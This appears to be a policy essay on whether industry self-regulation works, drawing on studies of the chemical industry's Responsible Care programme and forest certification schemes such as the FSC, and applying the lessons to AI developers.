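An industry that wants to act together usually starts a programme with a written code. If nobody checks the members, the programme may attract firms with bad records, which gain much more from joining than the little that firms with good records gain. Membership makes them look like the other members and may help them argue in court that they were not negligent. This is adverse selection, and it resembles the problem Akerlof described in the used-car market. Members may also spend less on safety once they have these benefits, which economists call moral hazard.

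Lenox distinguishes four kinds of firm by whether they join a self-regulation programme and whether they improve. Leaders do both, and free riders do neither. Laggards join without improving, which harms the leaders by making membership a poor guide to quality. Loners improve without joining, sometimes because laggards have damaged the programme's reputation.

Firms have few ways to punish laggards. In some New England fishing communities, lobster catchers cut the buoys off the traps of people who take too much. But companies cannot destroy a rival's property, and competition law stops them from organising a boycott. Even a trade association's fines may worry the authorities. Firms can expel a laggard, but it can then carry on as a free rider. This is a missing-institution gap among the firms themselves. A government could let them punish one another more harshly, but they might use that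 power to fix prices or keep out new competitors.

Expulsion still seems to help. Lenox describes a comparison of four trade-association programmes, covering more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. At least one programme was more likely to attract dirtier firms, while another was more likely to attract cleaner ones. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Four programmes are too few to show that expulsion was the reason, and Lenox presents this explanation as speculation.

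### Clubs with a valuable name

Expulsion hurts a firm only if membership is worth having. Potoski and Prakash built a theory of voluntary programmes on this point, drawing on the economist James Buchanan's 1965 work on club goods. Many members can enjoy a club good at once, such as an uncrowded golf course, but its providers can exclude outsiders. In a voluntary programme, the club good is the programme's reputation, which members gain mainly by meeting standards stricter than the law. The public gets cleaner air or safer products, and customers, investors and regulators reward members because the programme's name marks them as better than their rivals.

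This turns part of the shared reputation into a benefit that only members get. In the five-firm example, a firm loses 4 by buying safeguards when there is no threat of a law. If membership brought each complying firm an extra 5 in sales or goodwill, every firm would buy them, whatever the others did. But the extra 5 must go only to firms that comply.

An effective club needs someone to pay for setting it up, and it must attract members, stop them from cheating, and find outsiders willing to reward them. Strict standards make the club's name more valuable but deter firms from joining, while lax ones attract more firms but change little. A larger club is better known, but membership doesn't distinguish a firm if every firm belongs. Some programmes get round this with tiers, such as the Silver, Gold and Platinum ratings in the LEED scheme for green buildings.

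Potoski and Prakash list three "swords" against cheating: outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. In *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, McEvoy and Stranlund (2007) criticize theorists for neglecting the cost of such enforcement, which somebody has to bear even when the agreement is voluntary.

The club's sponsors can cheat too. They may build a reputation on strict standards and then quietly relax them, because a reputation is slow to change. Or they may tighten the standards after members have spent too much to leave. Requiring a large majority for any change protects against both. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, needs approval from two-thirds of the members who helped draft a standard and three-quarters of all who vote.

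The same organisation runs ISO 14001, a standard for how firms manage their effects on the environment. Potoski and Prakash tested the theory earlier in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, using data on 3,709 American facilities, 151 of them certified. They estimated that certification reduced the time a facility spent in breach of clean-air rules by about 25 days a year. That estimate relies heavily on a statistical correction for which facilities chose to join. On the averages they report, certified facilities were in breach 11.4% of the time and others 12.5%, a difference of only about four days a year.

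ISO 14001 required annual audits for recertification but seems to have had no way to punish members that fell short. If the estimate is right, audits can have some effect without sanctions. But the certified facilities were also subject to government inspection, and Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the programme would have worked under weaker laws.

### Does the AI industry meet the conditions?

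Andrew King's essay for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, names three features of effective programmes: direct sanctions, impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules. The table adds the conditions that follow from the models and compares them with the AI industry in December 2026.

| Condition for success | Does the AI industry meet it? |
|---|---|
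| A few firms have most of the reputation at stake | Mostly. A handful of companies dominate public attention. |
| Outsiders judge the firms together | Probably, at least after serious incidents. |
| Good conduct can avert a law that firms expect | Partly. More than twenty countries want mandatory tests, but the United States did not join their call. |
| Most of the harm comes back to the firms | Doubtful. An attack using AI could hurt people with no connection to the developer. |
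| Impartial outsiders check compliance | Not yet. The White House accord has no deadline for a finished audit. |
| Firms that cheat face sanctions | No. The accord has no penalties. |
| Only firms that comply receive the benefits | Hardly. The accord's four commitments reserve nothing for signers. |
| Firms have a forum for revising the rules | Yes, in the Frontier Model Forum. |
| New firms cannot easily enter and undercut the rules | No. |
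| Breaking ranks brings little reward | No. |

The best reason to expect competing AI firms to police themselves is that only a few companies lead the industry. Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, searched for past efforts by private actors to restrain a dangerous technology and studied six, including the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits for genetic engineering. Such efforts seemed more likely when the risk was vivid, the field was small and the government looked ready to step in. Four companies had 80% of the synthetic DNA market, and large pharmaceutical customers pressed them to screen their orders. Loke suggests that the AI field as a whole may be too big for this, but that the groups trying to build artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities, may be few enough. This is weak evidence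 at most, because it rests on six cases, many of them from biotechnology.

New firms weaken that advantage. Suppose a sixth firm joins the five-firm industry and buys no safeguards. If lawmakers insist on compliance by everyone, the probability of the law goes back to 0.6. Each set of safeguards is then worth only 5 to the firm that pays 10 for it, so the original five stop buying them too. Compliance could survive if lawmakers judged only the original five, but lawmakers would need to be able to tell the firms apart. New AI developers can become important quickly. Both xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek were founded in 2023, and DeepSeek signed none of the three main pledges that governments have brokered.

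DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, as several other developers do. Anyone with suitable computers can run an open-weight model and alter it to remove its safeguards. Even if every developer joined a club, the club could not audit or expel all of these users, and the developer could not recall the copies. An attack with such a model might still damage the reputation of companies that keep their weights private.

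The large rewards for being first may be the hardest obstacle. In the five-firm example, when all five comply, each is 8 better off than if it dropped out. If skipping the safeguards let a firm release its product early, and the head start were worth 9, universal compliance would no longer be stable. An AI developer that reaches the market months ahead may win customers, investors and researchers worth far more than its safeguards cost. To keep firms in the agreement, the penalty for leaving would have to outweigh that gain, and competition law limits the penalties that rivals can impose on one another.

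## Did Responsible Care make the chemical industry safer?

Responsible Care is the chemical industry's safety and environmental programme. Throughout the 1990s, the American trade association that ran it expelled no member for breaking the rules and required none to have an independent audit. Its record therefore shows what a shared reputation can achieve when nobody punishes rule-breaking. Members do not seem to have cut their toxic pollution any faster than other chemical firms. They may have prevented some serious accidents, at least in the early years.

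### How the programme began and what it required

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A year later the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, also leaked. The public blamed the whole industry. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. One company's good conduct could do little about this. Von Knebel writes in *Responsible Care & Security Code* that Dow Canada found in surveys that people living within about six kilometres of its plants had opinions about Dow itself, while people farther away judged it by the industry's reputation.

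The Canadian trade association was the first to make Responsible Care compulsory for its members. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, followed in October 1989. It had about 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output, and a member could avoid the programme only by leaving. Before the public launch, the association tested its publicity on focus groups and chose to stress a "commitment to improve performance" because that message did best.

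Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution prevention, process safety, workers' health, emergency planning with local communities, distribution, and "product stewardship", which extends a firm's responsibility to its suppliers and customers. They specified activities rather than results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could have complied by redesigning a production process or using less paper in its offices.

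Each year, every firm rated its own progress from 1 (no action) to 6 (reassessing practices already in place), and its chief executive signed the rating. The association's stated policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the codes. In practice, it used what one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", relying on embarrassment, especially at meetings where chief executives put pressure on their slower colleagues.

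The programme seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm did more damage to the others after the industry's crisis, but less once Responsible Care existed. This does not prove that firms behaved better, because a trade association can protect its members, as King and Lenox observe, by changing what the public thinks, unlike people who share a fishery, who can save it only by catching fewer fish.

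### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested the programme using the Toxics Release Inventory, a register in which American factories must by law report their releases of listed chemicals. They covered 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they estimated each facility's expected pollution from its size, its branch of the industry and the year, and scored it by how far its actual pollution was above or below that estimate.

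The firms that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than the rest, so they had more to lose from a bad industry reputation. They were also dirtier than other firms in the same branch. That fits adverse selection, although King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms kept joining in large numbers after 1990 or that clean ones left. Members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their releases more carefully.

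Firms that choose to join may differ from others in ways that also affect how fast they improve, so King and Lenox adjusted for size, starting pollution and other measured characteristics. After this adjustment, members improved more slowly than non-members, and the difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. They also used a fixed-effects model, which removes every lasting difference between firms by comparing each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. Firms again improved more slowly as members, but the difference was no longer significant. Few firms had joined or left, so this second estimate was imprecise. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that members had not outpaced non-members than that members had lagged behind.

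The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn campaigners' attention to the firms outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate the programme's effect.

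Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought these data too weak to settle the matter. King and Lenox had estimated the size of plants in earlier years partly from a production figure that plants reported inconsistently. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

In their working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for what economists call an instrument, in this case something that made a firm more likely to join Responsible Care but had no direct effect on pollution at the plant they were studying. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it has to do part of the work anyway, so it is more likely to join and bring in its Louisiana plant too. If the Louisiana plant then becomes cleaner than similar plants outside the programme, membership is a plausible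 cause. The method would mislead if Dow also used what it had learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had to assume that this did not happen.

The working paper covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and measured toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee. Members' plants were an estimated 5% dirtier than comparable plants, but the margin of error ran from 2% cleaner to 12% dirtier. The 7–9% increase in the paper's summary appeared only when Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated the effect separately for different periods, and it was significant only at the 10% level, a looser test than the usual 5%.

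The published article, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reports much larger increases, of 15.9% in total toxicity-weighted pollution and 15.1% in pollution intensity. The working paper's 5% was also for intensity, so the switch to total pollution does not explain the difference. The article used a larger sample, of 3,278 plants, and somewhat different instruments. Such choices clearly matter, because one alternative model in the working paper gave an increase of 11%, which, like the 5%, was not significant. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

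The unadjusted figures look better for the programme. Between 1990 and 2000, average air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and by 2.6% a year at others. But members started out dirtier, so they had more easy cuts to make. The case against Responsible Care depends on adjusting for such differences, so it is less convincing to anyone who distrusts the adjustments. Still, two teams adjusted for them in quite different ways, and neither found a benefit.

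Membership also brought rewards that did not depend on emissions. Von Knebel reports that some insurance brokers offered discounts of up to 30% on environmental liability cover, depending on how far a firm had implemented the codes. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that regulators may have watched members less closely, or that some firms treated joining as a substitute for reducing pollution.

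### Did members have fewer accidents?

Responsible Care began in response to the accident at Bhopal, so routine pollution may be the wrong test of it. When the commission that investigated the 2010 BP oil spill recommended that drilling companies set up a similar programme, nobody had tested whether Responsible Care prevented accidents.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or hospitalized at least three. Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants. Because firms chose whether to join, they used the share of hazardous air pollutants in a firm's toxic releases as an instrument for membership. The law already required firms to control these pollutants, which made it cheaper to accept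 the pollution code. Equipment that cleans exhaust gases does little to prevent falls or explosions, so this share should not affect accidents directly.

The table gives their estimates for members' plants, in accidents per 100 plants a year.

| Type of accident | Without the programme | With the programme | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Process-safety accidents and those involving breaches related to the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
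| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 |

The first row amounts to a fall of 69%. But the first two results are significant only at the 10% level, and the third is not significant. The sizes of the estimates are also hard to believe. They imply that, without the programme, members' plants would have had serious accidents almost four times as often as other plants did. The accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first, so they cannot have been more common. A simpler method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave an estimated fall of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. That would still be a worthwhile improvement, but matching cannot account for unmeasured differences between the plants.

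If the programme did prevent accidents but not pollution, the most likely reason is that firms pay for their own accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran cite an estimate of $26 million for property damage alone, and a firm with fewer accidents can also expect lower liability and insurance costs. Prevention can be fairly cheap, because workers have their own reasons to cooperate once managers take safety seriously. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals on the register, so a firm could spend a lot and get little back.

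A firm that loses money from accidents should want to prevent them whether or not it joins a programme, so it is unclear why joining would make a difference. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the programme made senior managers pay attention. Chief executives had to sign a yearly report and face their peers, and plants had to audit themselves, so firms may have noticed savings they had missed. Managers may also have taken the safety codes more seriously because they remembered Bhopal. The accident figures are not enough to separate these explanations.

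Any benefit seems to have faded. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar method to 1995 to 2010 and found no significant difference between members and other firms. Perhaps the early members had already made the easiest improvements, or the rest of the industry had caught up. The law had also moved closer to the codes. Federal process-safety rules arrived in 1992, and von Knebel reports that government requirements covered about 13% of the programme's content in its early years and about 75% by 2000.

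### Peer pressure and expulsion

The programme required members to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, telephoned 192 members' facilities and asked nine questions about those policies. According to Li and colleagues, 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, just a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give the required information.

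The association gradually applied more pressure. In 1996 it gave members until the end of 1999 to put every practice in place, and it began naming slow firms to a board committee. Nash writes in *Industry Codes of Practice* that some firms reportedly resigned as a result. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on some parts of the codes and circulate the ranking among them.

Members could also volunteer for a review by industry managers and invited outsiders, and about half had done so by July 2000. The reviewers checked, for instance, whether a company had a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan would work. The company decided who could see the reviewers' report.

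The National Association of Chemical Distributors, which had its own code, was stricter. It suspended several firms for missing its first self-assessment deadline in 1992, ended three memberships in 1995, and later removed nine more firms that refused on-site audits. Lenox's comparison of trade associations gives some tentative support to this stricter approach.

The distributors' association could risk expelling firms because distributors had come to value membership. Responsible Care required manufacturers to check how distributors handled chemicals, and a manufacturer could stop dealing with any distributor that fell short. Distributors were tired of a different inspection from every supplier and wanted one audit that many suppliers would accept. Nash suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners. She offers this as a hypothesis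 because nobody had yet measured whether the distributors' stricter code led to better results.

### Did outside certification help?

In June 2002 the American Chemistry Council voted to require members to get certified by outside auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete the first round and had to renew every three years. A firm that failed could lose its membership. Firms chose their own auditors, though, and the auditors did not have to visit every site. A firm with 26 to 40 sites had to open at least six to them, and one with more than 40 had to open at least eight.

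Non-members faced no such requirement, so economists could compare how the two groups changed after 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Both findings held when the economists accounted for firms choosing whether to join.

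The accident study could have missed a modest improvement because serious accidents are rare. The 2014 draft, which used a somewhat larger sample, recorded only 150 in sixteen years. Emissions are easier to track, so the lack of any visible effect on them is stronger evidence against the program. One plausible reason for that result is that auditors certified a firm's management system rather than any level of emissions.

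These findings complicate King and Lenox's suggestion that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders". King and Lenox had cited the American nuclear industry's safety institute as a success. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Certification brought informed outsiders into Responsible Care, but none of them could close a plant.

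### The Security Code

The programme had a clearer influence on federal security rules. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, politicians feared that terrorists would target chemical plants, and in 2002 the American Chemistry Council added a Security Code to Responsible Care. Under the code, a firm scores each site on how hard it would be to attack, how severe the consequences would be and how attractive a target it is. The total score puts the site in one of four tiers, and the firm deals with the riskiest sites first. It examines each site's weak points in a "security vulnerability assessment", makes improvements, and has outsiders such as firefighters or police officers verify them.

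Von Knebel traces several features of the federal Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to this code, including the risk tiers, the vulnerability assessments and the order of the steps. But the government relied on its own inspectors, and it took most of its list of dangerous chemicals from the Environmental Protection Agency.

An industry representative told a Senate hearing that members had invested more than $17 billion in security under the code. That spending is evidence of effort, but it doesn't measure how much safer the plants became. As with accidents, firms had their own good reasons to spend the money. Fences and cameras also protect a company's property from ordinary criminals, and von Knebel reports that federal recognition of the code shielded firms that followed it from liability for losses in a terrorist attack.

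### The industry's own account

The industry presents Responsible Care as a record of steady improvement. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% and greenhouse gas intensity by 14% since 2017, and that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits.

A year earlier, the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reported a 2% rise in hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and a 14% increase in the number of facilities reporting them. The 2024 edition also reported a 45% fall in total emissions of sulphur oxides, but the 2025 edition reported a 39% fall in their intensity instead, so readers cannot compare the two figures. Because the data cover only members, they cannot show whether the programme caused the changes.

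A better defence is that studies of emissions miss part of what the programme did. Nash describes research at 16 mid-sized firms in 1995. Some said that Responsible Care had hardly affected them, while others called it a "whole new way of thinking". But all 16 had begun to audit the safety of the carriers that transported their chemicals, and a handful had stopped using distributors that fell short. Nearly all had also involved their employees more in relations with local communities.

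### Which gaps did the programme narrow?

Responsible Care narrowed the information gap mainly within the industry, where members learned about one another's methods and eventually saw how they ranked. Outsiders learned much less. Li and colleagues repeatedly called and emailed the American Chemistry Council to ask which firms had belonged to the programme, but it refused to tell them.

Most of the independent evidence about members' pollution and accidents comes from reports that the law required from both members and non-members. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers' system cards are closer to Responsible Care's self-assessments than to the Toxics Release Inventory, because each developer largely decides what to include.

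The programme did little to resolve contested norms. Members agreed that pollution should fall, but the codes did not specify how far, so a plant's managers and its neighbours could still disagree about how much was acceptable.

The association did not become the missing institution either. It could expel members but chose not to, and expulsion would not have closed a dangerous plant. The Security Code did more to fill this kind of gap because it gave the government a working model to adapt, but the power to inspect plants and enforce the rules came from federal law.

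## What did forest certification change?

Under forest certification, an auditor checks how an owner manages a forest, and products made from its wood can then carry a label that retailers and shoppers recognise. The best-known scheme is the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which campaigners and a few businesses founded in 1993. It required outside audits, which Responsible Care did not in the 1990s, and it let environmental groups vote on the rules. This produced a detailed standard on a subject where governments had failed to agree. The effect on forests varied. Researchers linked certification to less clearing in Chile and more large mammals in Central Africa, but found no effect on clearing in Mexico.

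### After the treaty failed

In the 1980s environmental groups pressed governments to stop the destruction of tropical forests. *Explaining variation in the multiplicity of private social and environmental regulation* (Turcotte, Reinecke and den Hond, 2013) recounts how governments tried and failed to respond. In 1986 countries that produced or bought tropical timber created an international organisation, which considered a certification scheme but rejected it. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments could not agree on the content of a forest convention, mainly because each country wanted to decide for itself how to use its forests. Later United Nations talks also failed.

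According to *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?* (Cashore, Auld and colleagues, 2007), the failure at Rio led many leading environmental groups to turn to eco-labels. The conservation organisation WWF, other campaigners and some small producers and furniture makers, from more than 25 countries, then set up the FSC. They did not need governments' consent. If large retailers insisted on labelled wood, forest owners would have to follow the rules to sell to them.

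Governments disagreed about whether an international body should have any say over forests, so the failed treaty seems to be more than a missing-institution gap. Dingwerth (2017), in *Field Recognition and the State Prerogative*, points out that industrialised countries may have wanted an agreement, while the countries with much of the remaining forest denied that there was a gap to fill. More information about deforestation would not have settled this disagreement.

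The economic theory of self-regulation would explain the FSC differently, as a way for timber companies to protect a shared reputation. The sociologist Tim Bartley challenged this kind of explanation in 2007, arguing in a passage quoted by Turcotte and colleagues that private standards reflect "negotiated settlements and institution-building projects that arise out of conflicts" among states, campaigners and firms. One of his examples is Austria, which passed a law in 1992 requiring labels on tropical timber. Austria backed down after Malaysia and Indonesia objected that the law broke international trade rules. It then funded private certification, which those rules did not restrict in the same way.

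Market demand still mattered, but campaigning created much of it. *Emerging Private Governance* (Auld, 2012) describes research on how campaigners got large corporate buyers to demand certified products, and on the American foundations that organised and paid for those campaigns. Someone may likewise have to persuade customers to care about AI safety before they reward safe developers.

### Giving opponents votes

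Each member of the FSC belongs to one of three chambers. The economic chamber includes forest owners, timber companies and retailers, the social chamber includes trade unions and indigenous people's organisations, and the environmental chamber includes conservation groups. Each chamber has a third of the votes in the general assembly, the FSC's highest decision-making body. Within each chamber, members from richer countries (the "North") and poorer ones (the "South") each hold half of the votes. If a chamber had 60 Northern members and 20 Southern ones, each Southern member's vote would count three times as much as a Northern one's.

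A motion needs a majority in every chamber, so the environmental and social members cannot impose a rule that most of the economic chamber opposes, even though together they have two-thirds of the votes. Timber companies cannot take over the assembly by recruiting more timber companies, because the economic chamber has one-third of the votes however many members it has.

One reason the founders chose this design was that no government had authorised them to make rules for other people's forests. Dingwerth explains that they based their claim to do so partly on the fairness of their procedures. Many of them also came from grassroots environmental groups and believed in democracy for its own sake. But they gave no chamber to the governments whose disagreement had blocked the treaty.

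Members agreed on principles, which now number ten and cover workers' rights, indigenous people's rights, the environmental effects of logging and the protection of especially valuable forests, among other matters. More than two dozen countries have developed national standards that turn these principles into requirements suited to local conditions.

The FSC's votes settled the norm only for those who accepted the result, since a timber company that disliked the rules could stay out and a campaigning group that found them too weak could leave. Still, a timber company in the FSC has to win some of its critics' votes, whereas an AI developer that only consults its critics about a capability threshold keeps the final decision.

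### From the forest to the shop

The FSC relies on independent certifying bodies to inspect forests, and these bodies must show that they follow its procedures. *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2015) describes how the certifier inspects the forest and issues "corrective action requests", which list what the manager must change. A forest management certificate lasts five years, with an inspection each year, and the certifier can withdraw it if the manager is too slow to fix a problem. Forest owners pay their certifiers, an arrangement that also causes trouble in factory audits.

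Suppose the owner of a certified forest sells logs to a sawmill, which sells boards to a trader, who sells them to a furniture factory. The factory can put the certification label on its tables only if each of these three businesses has a "chain of custody" certificate, which shows that it can keep track of certified wood. The label can therefore be wrong even if the forest is well managed, because it also depends on honest records at each business. A third type of certificate, for "controlled wood", lets companies mix certified wood with some kinds of uncertified wood.

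### The industry's own labels

In 1941 the trade association of American timber companies launched its own label, the American Tree Farm System, to counter "the twin threats of forest fires and government regulation" of private land. A US Forest Service official suspected that its real purpose was to keep regulators away. Turcotte and colleagues report that the programme at first concentrated on preventing fires and neglected soil, water and wildlife, and that some certified owners broke its rules. A few years after the launch, the programme tightened its controls and began to cover how owners grew and harvested their trees.

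Many timber producers thought the FSC too rigid, too expensive and unsuited to small owners. In 1994 the American Forest & Paper Association, the industry's trade group, responded with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI). European forest owners and companies followed in 1999 with a scheme now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC). It recognises certificates that national schemes, including the SFI, issue under their own standards.

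Competition of this kind could push standards down, if companies choose the easiest label, or up, if buyers compare labels and reward the strictest. Auld describes studies that support each view. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, traced part of the disagreement to differences in what scholars mean by a strict standard. A scheme can cover more issues, make more of its requirements mandatory and specific, or require better performance on a given issue. Adding a vague paragraph on wildlife, for example, makes a scheme broader but adds little to what it requires.

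A comparison of the Forest Stewardship Council's (FSC) American standard with the Sustainable Forestry Initiative's (SFI) on 48 issues between 2008 and 2016 found that the range of issues each covered hardly changed. Both schemes' requirements became more specific, the FSC's more so. The rules the FSC added were also more likely to cost companies money, while many of the SFI's additions may have benefited them.

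The two standards often treated the same subject very differently. For instance, the FSC required the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous people, while the SFI required a written policy acknowledging a commitment to respect their rights. A shopper who saw either label would have had no easy way to know this.

The written rules therefore did not weaken, though the gap between them grew. The comparison leaves out how carefully auditors applied the rules, and it does not establish that competition caused the changes. It does show that a vote cannot settle a dispute over a norm if the losing side can start its own label.

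### What happened in the forests

In Mexico, certified forests tended to be larger and farther from cities, where people clear less land anyway. Blackman and colleagues therefore matched 64 certified forests, most of them owned by communities, with similar uncertified ones in the same regions. They used satellite images to measure how much of each forest disappeared every year from 2001 to 2012. They also compared each forest with itself over time, as King and Lenox did with chemical firms.

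The study found no sign that certification reduced deforestation. The average forest in the matched sample lost about 0.11% of its area a year. Certification was associated with an extra loss of 0.03 percentage points, which chance could easily explain. The margin of error also includes a reduction of roughly a quarter, so the study may have missed a modest benefit. Separate tests by region, logging method and years since certification found no significant effect either. The published version, *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter, 2018), reached the same conclusion.

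Auditors may not have asked certified forests in Mexico to change much. Blackman, Raimondi and Cubbage (2014), in *Does Forest Certification in Developing Countries Have Environmental Benefits?*, examined 1,162 corrective action requests at 35 of these forests. Most of the requests concerned minor procedural points, and they dealt more with social, economic and legal matters than with the environment.

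*Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) compared 67 villages in Indonesian Borneo that overlapped with certified logging areas to similar villages in uncertified ones. It estimated that certification cut deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008, though this was significant only at the looser 10% level. Certification was also associated with a 31% fall in reports of air pollution and with less respiratory illness and malnutrition. But it increased "perforation", or gaps inside the forest, by about 4 square kilometres per village, probably because of selective logging.

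The deforestation figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Miteva and colleagues subtracted the forest lost between 2006 and 2008 from the forest lost between 2000 and 2006, then compared the results for certified and uncertified villages. But the first period is three times as long as the second. Suppose a certified village lost 3 points of forest cover every year and a matched uncertified village lost 2. The calculation gives 18 − 6 = 12 for the certified village and 12 − 4 = 8 for the uncertified one, so certification would seem to have saved 4 points even though neither village changed its rate of clearing. The certified villages were also in just four logging areas, most of which had been certified for about two years when the study period ended.

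Chile allows a comparison between rival schemes. By the end of the twentieth century, the main cause of deforestation there was landowners replacing natural forest with pine and eucalyptus plantations. Some companies joined the FSC, and others chose CERTFOR, which the forestry trade association had helped develop without environmental groups. After a campaign that included an advertisement in the *New York Times*, the two largest forestry companies also signed an agreement with environmental groups and the retailer Home Depot in which they promised not to clear natural forest. All three sets of rules prohibited further conversion of natural forest and required outside monitoring.

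*Impacts of nonstate, market-driven governance on Chilean forests* (Heilmayr and Lambin, 2016) compared how conversion changed after 2001 on participating properties and on similar properties outside the schemes. Together, the FSC, CERTFOR and the Home Depot agreement reduced the yearly rate of conversion by 2% to 23%. The FSC alone lowered it by an estimated 0.87 percentage points and the Home Depot agreement by 0.51. CERTFOR alone had no significant effect, although its written ban on conversion was much the same. The study found no sign that clearing had moved to neighbouring properties.

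The schemes preserved only about 3,800 hectares, while landowners in the study converted 124,000 hectares between 1986 and 2011. All the rules prohibited conversion, so any clearing on participating land after they took effect was a breach. The study also cannot prove that the FSC did better because environmental groups had helped write its rules. The FSC restricted certification of plantations that had replaced natural forest since 1994, so the companies that could join had already cleared less.

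The most encouraging results come from Gabon and the Republic of Congo. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues, 2024) compares seven certified logging areas, each paired with an uncertified one nearby, using nearly 1.3 million photographs from 474 automatic cameras. The cameras recorded mammals 1.5 times as often in the certified areas as in the uncertified ones. They recorded mammals over 10 kilograms 2.5 to 3.5 times as often, depending on the size class, but showed no difference for smaller ones.

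The likely reason is hunting, which targets large animals. Logging roads let hunters into remote forest, and certified companies have to close old roads, stop vehicles from carrying wild meat, offer workers other meat and send out patrols. Zwerts and colleagues also found fewer cartridges, snares and hunting camps in the certified areas. But they had no counts from before certification, so some of those areas may already have had more animals or more careful companies. Their team, like the Indonesian one, included researchers from WWF, which helped found the FSC. Independent teams should therefore repeat both studies, although the larger animals in Central Africa showed the same pattern in all seven pairs.

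### Why the results differ

Grabs, Auld and Cashore observe in *Private regulation, public policy, and the perils of adverse ontological selection* that scholars with the same evidence give widely divergent answers about which problems private regulation can solve. Researchers who study forests disagree partly because they measured different things. Auld reports that certification is better suited to addressing the degradation of working forests than deforestation, the complete loss of a forest. A logging company that wants to harvest again in thirty years has reason to keep the forest standing, but it may have much less reason to protect the gorillas that live there, and certification can give it one.

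The amount of harm left to prevent also varied. Certified forests in Mexico were losing about 0.1% of their area a year, so even perfect compliance would have saved little. In Chile, landowners in the study turned 38% of their natural forest into plantations over 25 years, and the properties that joined one of the three schemes had been cleared faster than others before they joined.

Who chose to certify probably matters most. Early promoters in Mexico looked for forests that already had good managers. Auld describes a similar tendency elsewhere, with certificates going mainly to large companies already subject to strict, well-enforced laws. Critics of Responsible Care worried about the reverse, adverse selection. An inspection before entry keeps out the worst managers, but it also attracts those who have little to change. A certificate for AI developers could likewise identify careful companies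 without making the others more careful.

Studies that ignore this self-selection tend to overstate certification's effect. Blackman and colleagues counted six other studies that tried to correct for it, and considered all but the Indonesian one consistent with their own result. One of the other five found that neither the FSC nor PEFC had made Swedish forest owners more likely to obey rules protecting valuable areas. Later evidence is a little more favourable. Zwerts and colleagues cite research from 2020 that associates FSC certification with less deforestation in the Congo Basin.

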